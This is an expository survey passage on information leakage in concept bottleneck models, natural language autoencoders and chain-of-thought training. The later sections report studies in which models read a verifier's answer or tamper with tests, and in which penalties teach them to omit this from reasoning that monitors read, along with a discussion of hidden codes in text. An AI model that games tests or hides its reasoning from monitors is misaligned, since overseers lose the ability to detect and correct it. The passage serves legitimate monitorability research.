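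Minimizing the concept loss sometimes requires the extra variation, because the loss is lowest when the output equals the true probability of the concept given the image. For example, a prediction of black wings should be less confident in a dark photograph than in a bright one. If one species usually lives in dense forest, where photographs tend to be darker, this difference in confidence helps to identify it.

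A stop-gradient therefore removes the reward for encoding extra information in the concepts, but it doesn't remove the information itself. The images differ in many ways, and a concept predictor passes on some of those differences, which the label predictor learns to use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states the common view that sequential training mitigates leakage. This is accurate, since the sequential x-ray models leaked much less than the joint ones, but sequential training doesn't prevent leakage entirely.

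Leakage also grows with the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values and asking which side each image was on. They trained the networks sequentially to tell odd digits from even ones among 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard values | Accuracy, soft values | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
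| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A network that received the pixels directly reached 99 per cent. With 100 soft values, most of the information needed for the task passed through the bottleneck. Hard values also became more useful, because 100 binary values describe an image fairly well even when no individual value has a meaning.

High accuracy is thus weak evidence that the concepts explain the label. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' sequential experiments, accuracy was 74.5 per cent with the true concepts and 95.9 per cent with the predicted ones. Squeezing the concept predictions into the range from 0 to 1 lowered the second figure to 89.5 per cent, although the data and the concepts had not changed.

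### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that soft concepts provide beyond what hard concepts provide. This is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$ from the first section, where $\hat C$ denotes the soft concepts and $C$ the hard ones.

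Take two equally common species with black wings. The hard value "yes" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. Suppose the soft value is 0.91 for 90 per cent of the first species and 0.97 for the rest, with the proportions reversed for the second species. Either value then identifies the species with 90 per cent confidence, which leaves

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

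The leakage is 0.53 bits. If every bird of the first species had 0.91 and every bird of the second had 0.97, the leakage would be the full 1 bit.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate this quantity, using the true annotations as the hard values, by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and the predicted concepts. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses. On synthetic data, the estimate fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in, and in a preliminary test with trained models it fell as $\lambda$ rose. Some estimates were negative, which the true quantity can't be. The method can also miss leakage if the second classifier fails to find the code.

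Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to locate the leakage. They grow a tree on hard concepts until it can't usefully split a group of examples further. Then they check whether the soft values of the concepts already used for that group can split it. They use the resulting drop in entropy to estimate the group's leakage. Their model uses soft values only in such groups, so a person can see which predictions depend on them.

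Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead score each concept by how much more it reveals about the label than its true value does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

A companion score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do. Parisini and colleagues tested whether leakage predicts how much accuracy a model loses when people replace its predicted concepts with the true ones. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the average CTL score and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

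High concept and label accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. In one study, two models trained on images of simple three-dimensional shapes both predicted every concept and label correctly. When given the true concepts instead of their own predictions, one model predicted labels as accurately as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model was trained with a tenth of the first's weight on the concept loss. Increasing that weight generally reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, and with too much weight the models often failed to learn the label.

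CTL examines one concept at a time, so it would miss a code in which two concept values reveal the label only in combination. A low score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 and 0.108 for two models with richer concept representations. A fourth model scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

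Hard values are the obvious remedy, but they discard real uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues try to keep that uncertainty by running the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each answer to yes or no, and averaging the answers. Accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell to chance, 50 per cent, as it should. On another data set, where the concept is ambiguous only in examples with one of the labels, the method scored 95 per cent and ordinary hard values scored 52 per cent. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula counts that gain as leakage too, because it comes from information that the yes-or-no value doesn't contain. Lockhart and colleagues think a soft concept should reflect uncertainty, so the disagreement is about what a soft concept ordinarily means.

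### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the concept list is incomplete, as most real lists are. If the listed concepts don't determine the label, a model restricted to them can't be accurate.

The paper's main example uses only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model, which should leak very little, identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A second model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unlabelled outputs identified 73.3 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

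Additional outputs don't guarantee this result. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a small case in which the label depends on three independent concepts but the annotations cover only two. A model can reach 75 per cent accuracy using the true values of those two. A jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent by encoding the third concept in its predicted values for the other two. When they added an unlabelled output for the missing concept, that output didn't consistently represent it, and the other two predicted values still contained information about it.

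Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is an *intervention loss*, the label loss computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. To keep this loss low, the label predictor has to use the concepts as a person would set them, and the other outputs have to supply what the concepts lack. When the concept list was incomplete, several leaky models barely responded to corrections without this loss, but adding it made them respond well while remaining accurate.

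The paper calls leakage *benign* if the additional information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. For the model with 500 additional outputs, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model, compared with 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random starting points.

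This comparison shows less than it seems to, since five large weights can match while hundreds of small ones contribute much of the prediction. The additional outputs must matter a great deal, because the model remained more accurate than the independent one even when both received the true concepts.

The example also supports putting extra information in a separate channel more than it supports hiding it. The 500 outputs are a known place for extra information, like the fourth image channel that Chu and colleagues proposed for CycleGAN. Encoding the species in the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 is harder to defend, because correcting the value to 1 erases the code.

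Critics such as Parisini and colleagues worry that concept predictions can carry hidden information. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the predicted grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* likewise argues that such leakage makes models harder to interpret and correct.

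Espinosa Zarlenga shows that leakage doesn't always prevent useful corrections, but the paper's reply on interpretability is weaker. It notes that researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability and that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a prediction even without leakage. But if a model uses only hard concepts, its prediction follows entirely from the listed values, even when they are too few to identify the bird. With leakage, a person can read every value correctly and still not know why the model chose that species. The paper accepts that leakage may create safety problems when conditions change or when a model relies on misleading patterns.

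*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the label can be useful if developers control it well, but that information about one concept should never leak into another.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

The intervention loss covers the case in which a person has corrected every concept, but a doctor is more likely to check two or three. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found that partial corrections often make predictions worse.

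They also prove that a correction can do harm even when leakage very nearly meets both conditions for being benign. In their construction, the label is a number, such as $C + 3U$, that depends on a listed concept $C$ and an unlisted concept $U$, each 0 or 1. An additional output is 0 if the *predicted* value of $C$ equals $U$, and 1 if it doesn't. The label predictor recovers $U$ by comparing this output with the value of $C$ it receives.

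Suppose $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the label is 1, but the model predicts $C = 0$. The additional output is 0 because the predicted $C$ matches $U$. The label predictor correctly infers $U = 0$ and outputs 0, an error of 1. If a person then corrects $C$ to 1, the additional output is still 0, so the label predictor wrongly infers $U = 1$ and outputs 4, an error of 3. In this construction, corrections make wrong predictions worse without increasing their number.

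Verghese and colleagues then trained models on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198; with it, the same corrections lowered the label loss by 0.0019. But when they corrected the concepts one at a time in random order, the label loss rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2 per cent of the sequences. The largest increase in a model's loss averaged only 0.0054, but that loss is an average over many photographs, so the harm to a single prediction could be much larger.

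Adding a training penalty for any single correction that raises the loss reduced the problem. The share of sequences with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent and the average largest increase fell to 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy. The penalty has a stop-gradient at the predicted concepts, so training can reduce it by changing the additional outputs and the label predictor, but not by directly changing the concept values. In experiments on synthetic data, removing the stop-gradient made the concept predictions significantly less accurate.

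## Text used as the middle of an autoencoder

Annotators can check a predicted concept because its meaning is agreed in advance, but the numbers inside a language model have no agreed meaning. As the model reads a text, each layer represents every token as an *activation*, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The researchers judge the translation by how well a second network can turn it back into the original numbers.

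People read these descriptions to learn what a model has represented but not written. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes using them to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. But the training is a round trip through a description, as CycleGAN's is through a map, so it could also reward descriptions that carry information readers can't see.

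### From activation to text and back

Both networks start as copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* $V$ receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* $R$ reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the squared distance between this vector and the original:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big].$$

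The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA has an error of 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

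The description appears in the loss only as the input to $R$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content.

### Two updates with no gradient between them

The two networks learn from the same batch of descriptions but in different ways. The reconstructor learns by regression. It receives a description, and backpropagation adjusts its parameters to bring its output closer to the true activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

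$$r(h,z) = -\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

In the openly released version, the verbalizer is updated by a policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of several descriptions of the same activation. The reconstructor's gradient does not pass back through the text, and within each step the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

The reward still adapts the text to the reconstructor, through the same loop as in the coin-toss example. If the verbalizer happens to write "large" more often than "big" for activations from legal documents, the reconstructor learns by regression to use that difference, and the reward then reinforces the difference in the verbalizer.

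A short calculation shows how little the loss constrains meaning. For a given verbalizer, the best possible reconstructor outputs the average of all the activations that lead to a given description, $\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]$. (This ignores the requirement that outputs have length 1.) The remaining loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\|^2,$$

which depends only on how the descriptions sort activations into groups. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" wherever it now writes "dog" and vice versa, and the reconstructor made the same exchange, the loss would stay the same.

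Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Slava Chalnev, an independent researcher, arrived at nearly the same method at about the same time. Chalnev used the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and scored reconstructions by the angle between the original and reconstructed vectors. Chalnev also tried to send an approximate gradient through the text, so that the reconstruction error could train the verbalizer more directly, but had not got this to work. Such a gradient would give separate feedback on each word, which is closer to how CycleGAN learned its code.

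### Keeping the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first used unmodified copies of the model, but training was unstable because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. In some of these early runs, FVE increased while the descriptions became garbled, which shows that reconstruction can improve even as the text becomes useless to a person.

They made two changes. First, they started with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, read snippets of text and listed the features a model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before any reinforcement learning.

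The second was a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. With $V_0$ for the verbalizer after the supervised start, training maximises roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\|h-R(z)\|^2\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(V(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot\mid h)\big),$$

where the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of different texts have moved. This penalty is the nearest thing an NLA has to a local loss. It favours text that the starting verbalizer would have written about the same activation, whether or not that text is true.

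The penalty discourages a code but doesn't rule it out. Suppose $V_0$ would write "big" or "large" with equal probability. Letting the activation determine the word adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the divergence. This still lowers the total loss if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than $0.69\beta$.

With both changes, FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. The rise was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took much more training than the last. The descriptions remained readable English, though their writing quality declined steadily.

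### Rewording the descriptions

If the verbalizer hid a code in its choice of words, rewording the descriptions should damage the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more. But both of these rewrites removed information that any reader could have used, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

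Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separately tested an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. Denamganaï predicted that the two networks would have developed a private dialect. A model not involved in their training reworded 60 descriptions while keeping their meaning. Denamganaï then measured how far each rewording moved the reconstructed activation, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction from a different conversation's description. The median was 2.1 per cent, so the prediction failed.

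The result did not rule out a smaller code. Replacement words from the outside model did 7.3 points more damage on the same scale (standard error 3.4) than words the verbalizer had ranked highly. In 5 per cent of cases, a rewording that a judge model considered faithful moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to another conversation's. Denamganaï could not identify these cases by reading the text.

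Shuffling all the words in a description did more damage than paraphrasing it, with a median of 15.2 per cent. Denamganaï concludes that any convention between the two networks concerns word order. But word order also carries meaning in ordinary English, as in "the dog bit the man", so this comparison is weak evidence of a private convention.

These codes, if they exist, are much weaker than CycleGAN's, which imperceptible noise destroyed. This fits the earlier expectation that codes develop more slowly in text than in images. But the supervised start and the drift penalty may be just as important, and no experiment has separated their effects on hidden codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimization NLA training would probably lead to steganography, although they have not observed this in their own runs.

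### False claims that training does not remove

A more obvious problem is that many of the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading are false. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. False claims are often still related to the passage's subject. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64 per cent of claims about its themes, but only 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details.

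The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, because deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse trend when they retrained NLAs on three open models. An index combining the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text did not support 76 to 93 per cent of claims. Some of those claims might still be true of the model's internal processing, which this measure doesn't assess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may have found a flat rate instead because they studied Claude models, or because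 the two studies used different judges.

The descriptions nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave another language model a description without its source and asked it questions, such as which of ten passages came next. The model chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time with every NLA they tested. A description can therefore be useful as a whole even if most of its claims are unreliable.

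Denamganaï's experiments help explain why training tolerates false claims, because they suggest that the verbalizer gets almost no reward for correcting a single detail. In one description, the rewriting model made a claim false by changing only "trademark" to "copyright". Changes of this kind increased the reconstruction error by an average of only 0.06 degrees, compared with 1.78 degrees for a light paraphrase that kept every claim true and 23.86 degrees for a description of another conversation. The reconstructor ranked the original above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it ranked the original above versions with one false claim only 60 per cent of the time, and the margin of error included chance.

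### Starting from false descriptions

An experiment in the summer of 2026, which Lek and colleagues also discuss, tested how much reconstruction depends on true claims. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. For a control, they used the normal supervised start. For another NLA, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Shown an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. A separate model then judged the claims in the finished NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly true:

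| Supervised start | FVE before reinforcement learning | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. A claim counts as plausible here if it is true of the text, because nobody knows the full truth about the activation. The control's claims also became less plausible during training, which matches the trend Lek and colleagues found.

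Training removed useless text much more effectively than false text. In another version, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 training iterations. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor, whereas a false claim can help if it varies with the activation.

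The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true fragments were enough. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Tests of openly released NLAs in the forum post *some observations about nla explanations* also suggest that the final paragraph, which discusses the last token, matters most for reconstruction. When the researchers kept only that paragraph of the normal summaries, the resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67.

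Bazzani and Mossing (2026) further support this explanation in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained a reconstructor on Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Accurately quoting the end of a text could therefore account for much of an NLA's performance, whatever else the description contains.

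The other explanation is that Claude's false claims may vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor may learn which falsehoods go with which activations. For example, if Claude regularly made false claims about Portuguese fishing villages when the text was about textile workshops, the reconstructor could use those claims to identify textile workshops. The researchers compare this to *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers that the other model chose.

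Only the second explanation involves hidden information. Anyone can read a correctly quoted word, even if the claims around it are wrong. A false claim that stands for something else would mislead even a reader who understood every word. The evidence for the first explanation is stronger, but it doesn't rule out the second.

Paraphrasing would not necessarily reveal a code in the choice of claims. "The craft began in Portuguese fishing villages" and "Fishermen's villages in Portugal were where the craft started" make the same false claim, so a reconstructor that had learned to associate that claim with textile workshops could use either sentence. The small effects of rewording are evidence against a code in the exact wording, but much weaker evidence against one in the choice of claims.

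### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. They also object that the test isn't independent of the explanation, because the reconstructor has learned to read this verbalizer's descriptions.

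Given a description, Chalnev's reconstructor could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet the description could keep the structure of an event while getting the people and objects wrong. When the model's input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also warns that the verbalizer can do its own reasoning. If it infers from an activation that the model is reading a multiplication problem, it might solve the problem itself and report an answer that the activation did not contain. The description would then be wrong about the activation, even though it is true of the text.

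Better evidence comes from changing a description and observing the effect on the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 as it was about to complete a couplet ending in "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", edited related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two output vectors to the model's activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. The reconstructor had therefore mapped the edited words to something close to their ordinary meaning, rather than treating them as an arbitrary code.

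In another experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. The experiment shows that the content of the edit affects the model's choice, but not which of these the activation represents.

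Some information is also available to readers that were not trained with the reconstructor. Bazzani and Mossing asked the ordinary Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the original text. In a test by Anthropic, an automated investigator without access to a deliberately misaligned model's training data discovered the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3 per cent without one.

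Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses. They give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and they check important findings by other methods. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

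### Rewarding more than reconstruction

More training doesn't reliably make NLAs more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 training iterations on Qwen3-8B. All the scores improved during the first 100. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but scores fell on two tests: identifying the period of a book and naming a method the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. They suggest that the verbalizer may replace information useful to people with information more useful to the reconstructor.

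Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward. The original reward depends on a single best guess, so it can miss useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to left or right is informative, but the best guess is the average of the possible directions, which is zero with or without the description, so the reward doesn't increase.

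Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. In the example, the noisy copy might leave "up" and "right" as the likely directions, and the description would then settle the matter. These are the shares of claims that the source text did not support:

| Model | Original reward | Flow-NLA |
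|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Like the original, the new reward depends on how well a description helps recover the activation, not on whether its claims are true.

Bazzani and Mossing added such a check for the last 50 iterations of training, using a judge model that compared each description with the source text and several possible continuations. Accurate claims were rewarded and false ones penalized. Accuracy improved substantially, and most other scores hardly changed. In an earlier attempt that used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For example, it replaced "Korean language club at Loyola Chicago" with phrases such as "likely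 university setting".

This check works as a local loss for claims about the text. The judge could not verify claims about the model's inner state, so those claims received no reward or penalty.

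## How rewards change a language model's written reasoning

A language model that reasons before it answers writes text for its own later use, whereas in a natural language autoencoder one network writes text for another. The model's reasoning text, called the *chain of thought*, is an intermediate state because every word of the answer depends on it as well as on the question. Developers usually train such models with rewards for good answers. Many also want to read the reasoning, for example to check whether a model solved a programming task or only tampered with the tests.

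### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

Let $x$ be the question, $z = (z_1,\dots,z_m)$ the reasoning tokens and $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$ the answer tokens. If the response earns a reward $R$, the policy gradient has one sum for each part:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\left(\sum_{t=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})\right)\right],$$

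where $J$ is the average reward and $z_{<t}$ stands for the reasoning tokens before $z_t$.

$R$ multiplies both sums. Now suppose that the reward depends only on the answer, so $R = R_{\text{out}}(y)$. The first sum is still there. Averaging over all the answers the model might give after a particular piece of reasoning turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[Q(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big], \qquad Q(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[R_{\text{out}}(y)\big].$$

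$Q(z)$ is the average reward of the answers that follow the reasoning $z$. When developers say they don't train on the chain of thought, they usually mean that they don't score it, but the reward for the answer still trains it.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe this training as a search for reasoning that makes a high-reward answer likely. They also give a reason to expect that reasoning to be readable. Language models first learn from human writing, so the reasoning that helps them most is probably in ordinary language, and training then reinforces it. This argument relies on what the model learned before this training and doesn't show that the reward itself favours readable reasoning.

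### Rewards on the reasoning text

Developers can also score the reasoning directly, for its length or its language, or with a *monitor*, usually another language model that checks text for signs of unwanted behaviour. Call this reward $R_{\text{cot}}(z)$. The reasoning tokens then receive

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\big(Q(z) + R_{\text{cot}}(z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big].$$

The answer tokens receive nothing from $R_{\text{cot}}$ on average. Once $z$ is fixed, $R_{\text{cot}}(z)$ is a constant, and

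$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[R_{\text{cot}}(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big] = R_{\text{cot}}(z)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So a reward on the answer acts on the reasoning tokens, but a reward on the reasoning doesn't act on the answer tokens, except through the parameters that both share.

Experiments on whether scoring the reasoning makes it less useful to a monitor used to give inconsistent results. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting the outcome before training starts. It compares the text that $R_{\text{cot}}$ favours with the computation that $R_{\text{out}}$ requires:

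| Relation between the rewards | Condition | Example of a reward on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward | A penalty for reasoning about cheating, when cheating passes the tests |
| Independent | Some text scores well and also describes that computation accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters |
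| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model compute better answers | A reward for logically sound steps |

The framework predicts that rewards make a model's written reasoning less informative only when they conflict. If a model earns reward by cheating and loses reward by mentioning it, it cannot satisfy both rewards with an honest account. A requirement to write in capital letters creates no such conflict, because the model can still write that it is going to cheat.

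The researchers tested this on two tasks, inserting a backdoor into code and tracking a series of coin flips, with several pairs of rewards for each. As predicted, monitors detected much less after training with conflicting rewards, while the other rewards left detection about the same. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no harm. Some conflicts are easy to miss, as in the coin-flip task, where a length penalty was enough to create one because the shorter reasoning became ambiguous.

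The framework assumes that the reasoning is transparent at the start and that the developer knows which computation increases the output reward. The second assumption is harder to meet in practice. A penalty for reasoning about cheating does little damage when cheating doesn't increase the output reward, but it conflicts with that reward as soon as the model finds a flaw in the tests that nobody else has noticed.

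In the best-known result, which fits the framework, Baker and colleagues found that penalizing reasoning text can make it less informative while the unwanted behaviour continues. They suggested leaving the reasoning alone and using only monitors that see the output.

### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

Penalizing only the output doesn't fully protect the reasoning from the penalty's effects. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2026) trained models with a penalty that depended only on the output, and the penalized content became rarer in the reasoning too. They call this *feedback spillover*.

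Let $T(y)$ be the reward for completing the task and $P(y)$ the penalty on the output. The policy gradient splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

Penalizing a model for mentioning a subject in its answer can also change its written reasoning. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so reasoning that avoids a subject tends to lead to an answer that avoids it. Suppose a model mentions a shortcut in half of its reasoning texts and succeeds equally often with and without the mention. Its answer mentions the shortcut 80 per cent of the time if the reasoning did and 20 per cent of the time if not. With a penalty of 1 for each answer that mentions the shortcut, the average penalty is 0.8 when the reasoning mentions it and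 0.2 when it doesn't. The overall average is 0.5, so reasoning that mentions the shortcut has an advantage of −0.3 and reasoning that omits it has an advantage of +0.3. Training therefore makes the omission more common, even though the reasoning itself isn't scored.

The other route is the penalty in the second part. It concerns only the answer tokens, but it changes parameters that the model also uses to write its reasoning. In the simplest case, a single parameter $\theta$ sets the chance of writing a certain word to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ everywhere. At $\theta = 0$, the word appears half the time. If the penalty on the answer pushes $\theta$ down to −2, the word appears 12 per cent of the time in both the answer and the reasoning.

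Drori and colleagues' two mitigations each close one of these routes. *Reward targeting* removes $P$ from the first part, so the reasoning tokens receive only the task reward. *Mind and face*, an idea they take from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so the penalty changes only the second model's parameters. With both in place, the two models have separate gradients:

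$$\mathbb{E}\big[T\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{mind}}(z\mid x)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{face}}(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

Neither change touches the task reward, so the incentive from the worked example of hidden signals remains.

Spillover also complicates the DeepMind framework. A penalty on what the answer mentions is formally an output reward, but it partly acts like a direct penalty on the reasoning. If the model can only complete the task by doing the thing that the answer must not mention, the task reward and the penalty are in conflict, even though the developer never scored the reasoning.

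### Three environments

Drori and colleagues used small open models from the Qwen family and averaged their results over ten runs. In each environment, the reward was a task reward plus an output penalty. They also applied the check used for the penalty to the reasoning, but did not use the result in training.

In the first environment, Qwen3-8B had to solve a text puzzle and submit the answer by running a Python script. The researchers had altered the correct answer at random, so the model could reliably succeed only by reading the answer in the script that checked it. In some runs they penalized the word "verifier", and in others they penalized any output that a judge model classified as talking about reading the script. With either penalty, the model kept submitting the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often.

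In the second task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and received the penalty if its output contained the fully expanded derivative. In the third task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were chosen at random. The questions included a hint that revealed the answer, such as a professor's opinion, and a judge model penalized outputs that mentioned the hint.

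| Environment | Effect of the output penalty on the reasoning | With both mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle | Fewer mentions of reading the script | Spillover gone, reward still high |
| Polynomial derivative | Expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, same reward |
| Question with a hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions preserved, reward close to zero |

The mitigations did well in two of the three settings. In the third, each mitigation used alone preserved mentions of the hint but reduced the reward. A developer who wanted both the task reward and clean answers in that setting would have had to give up one of them or accept less informative reasoning.

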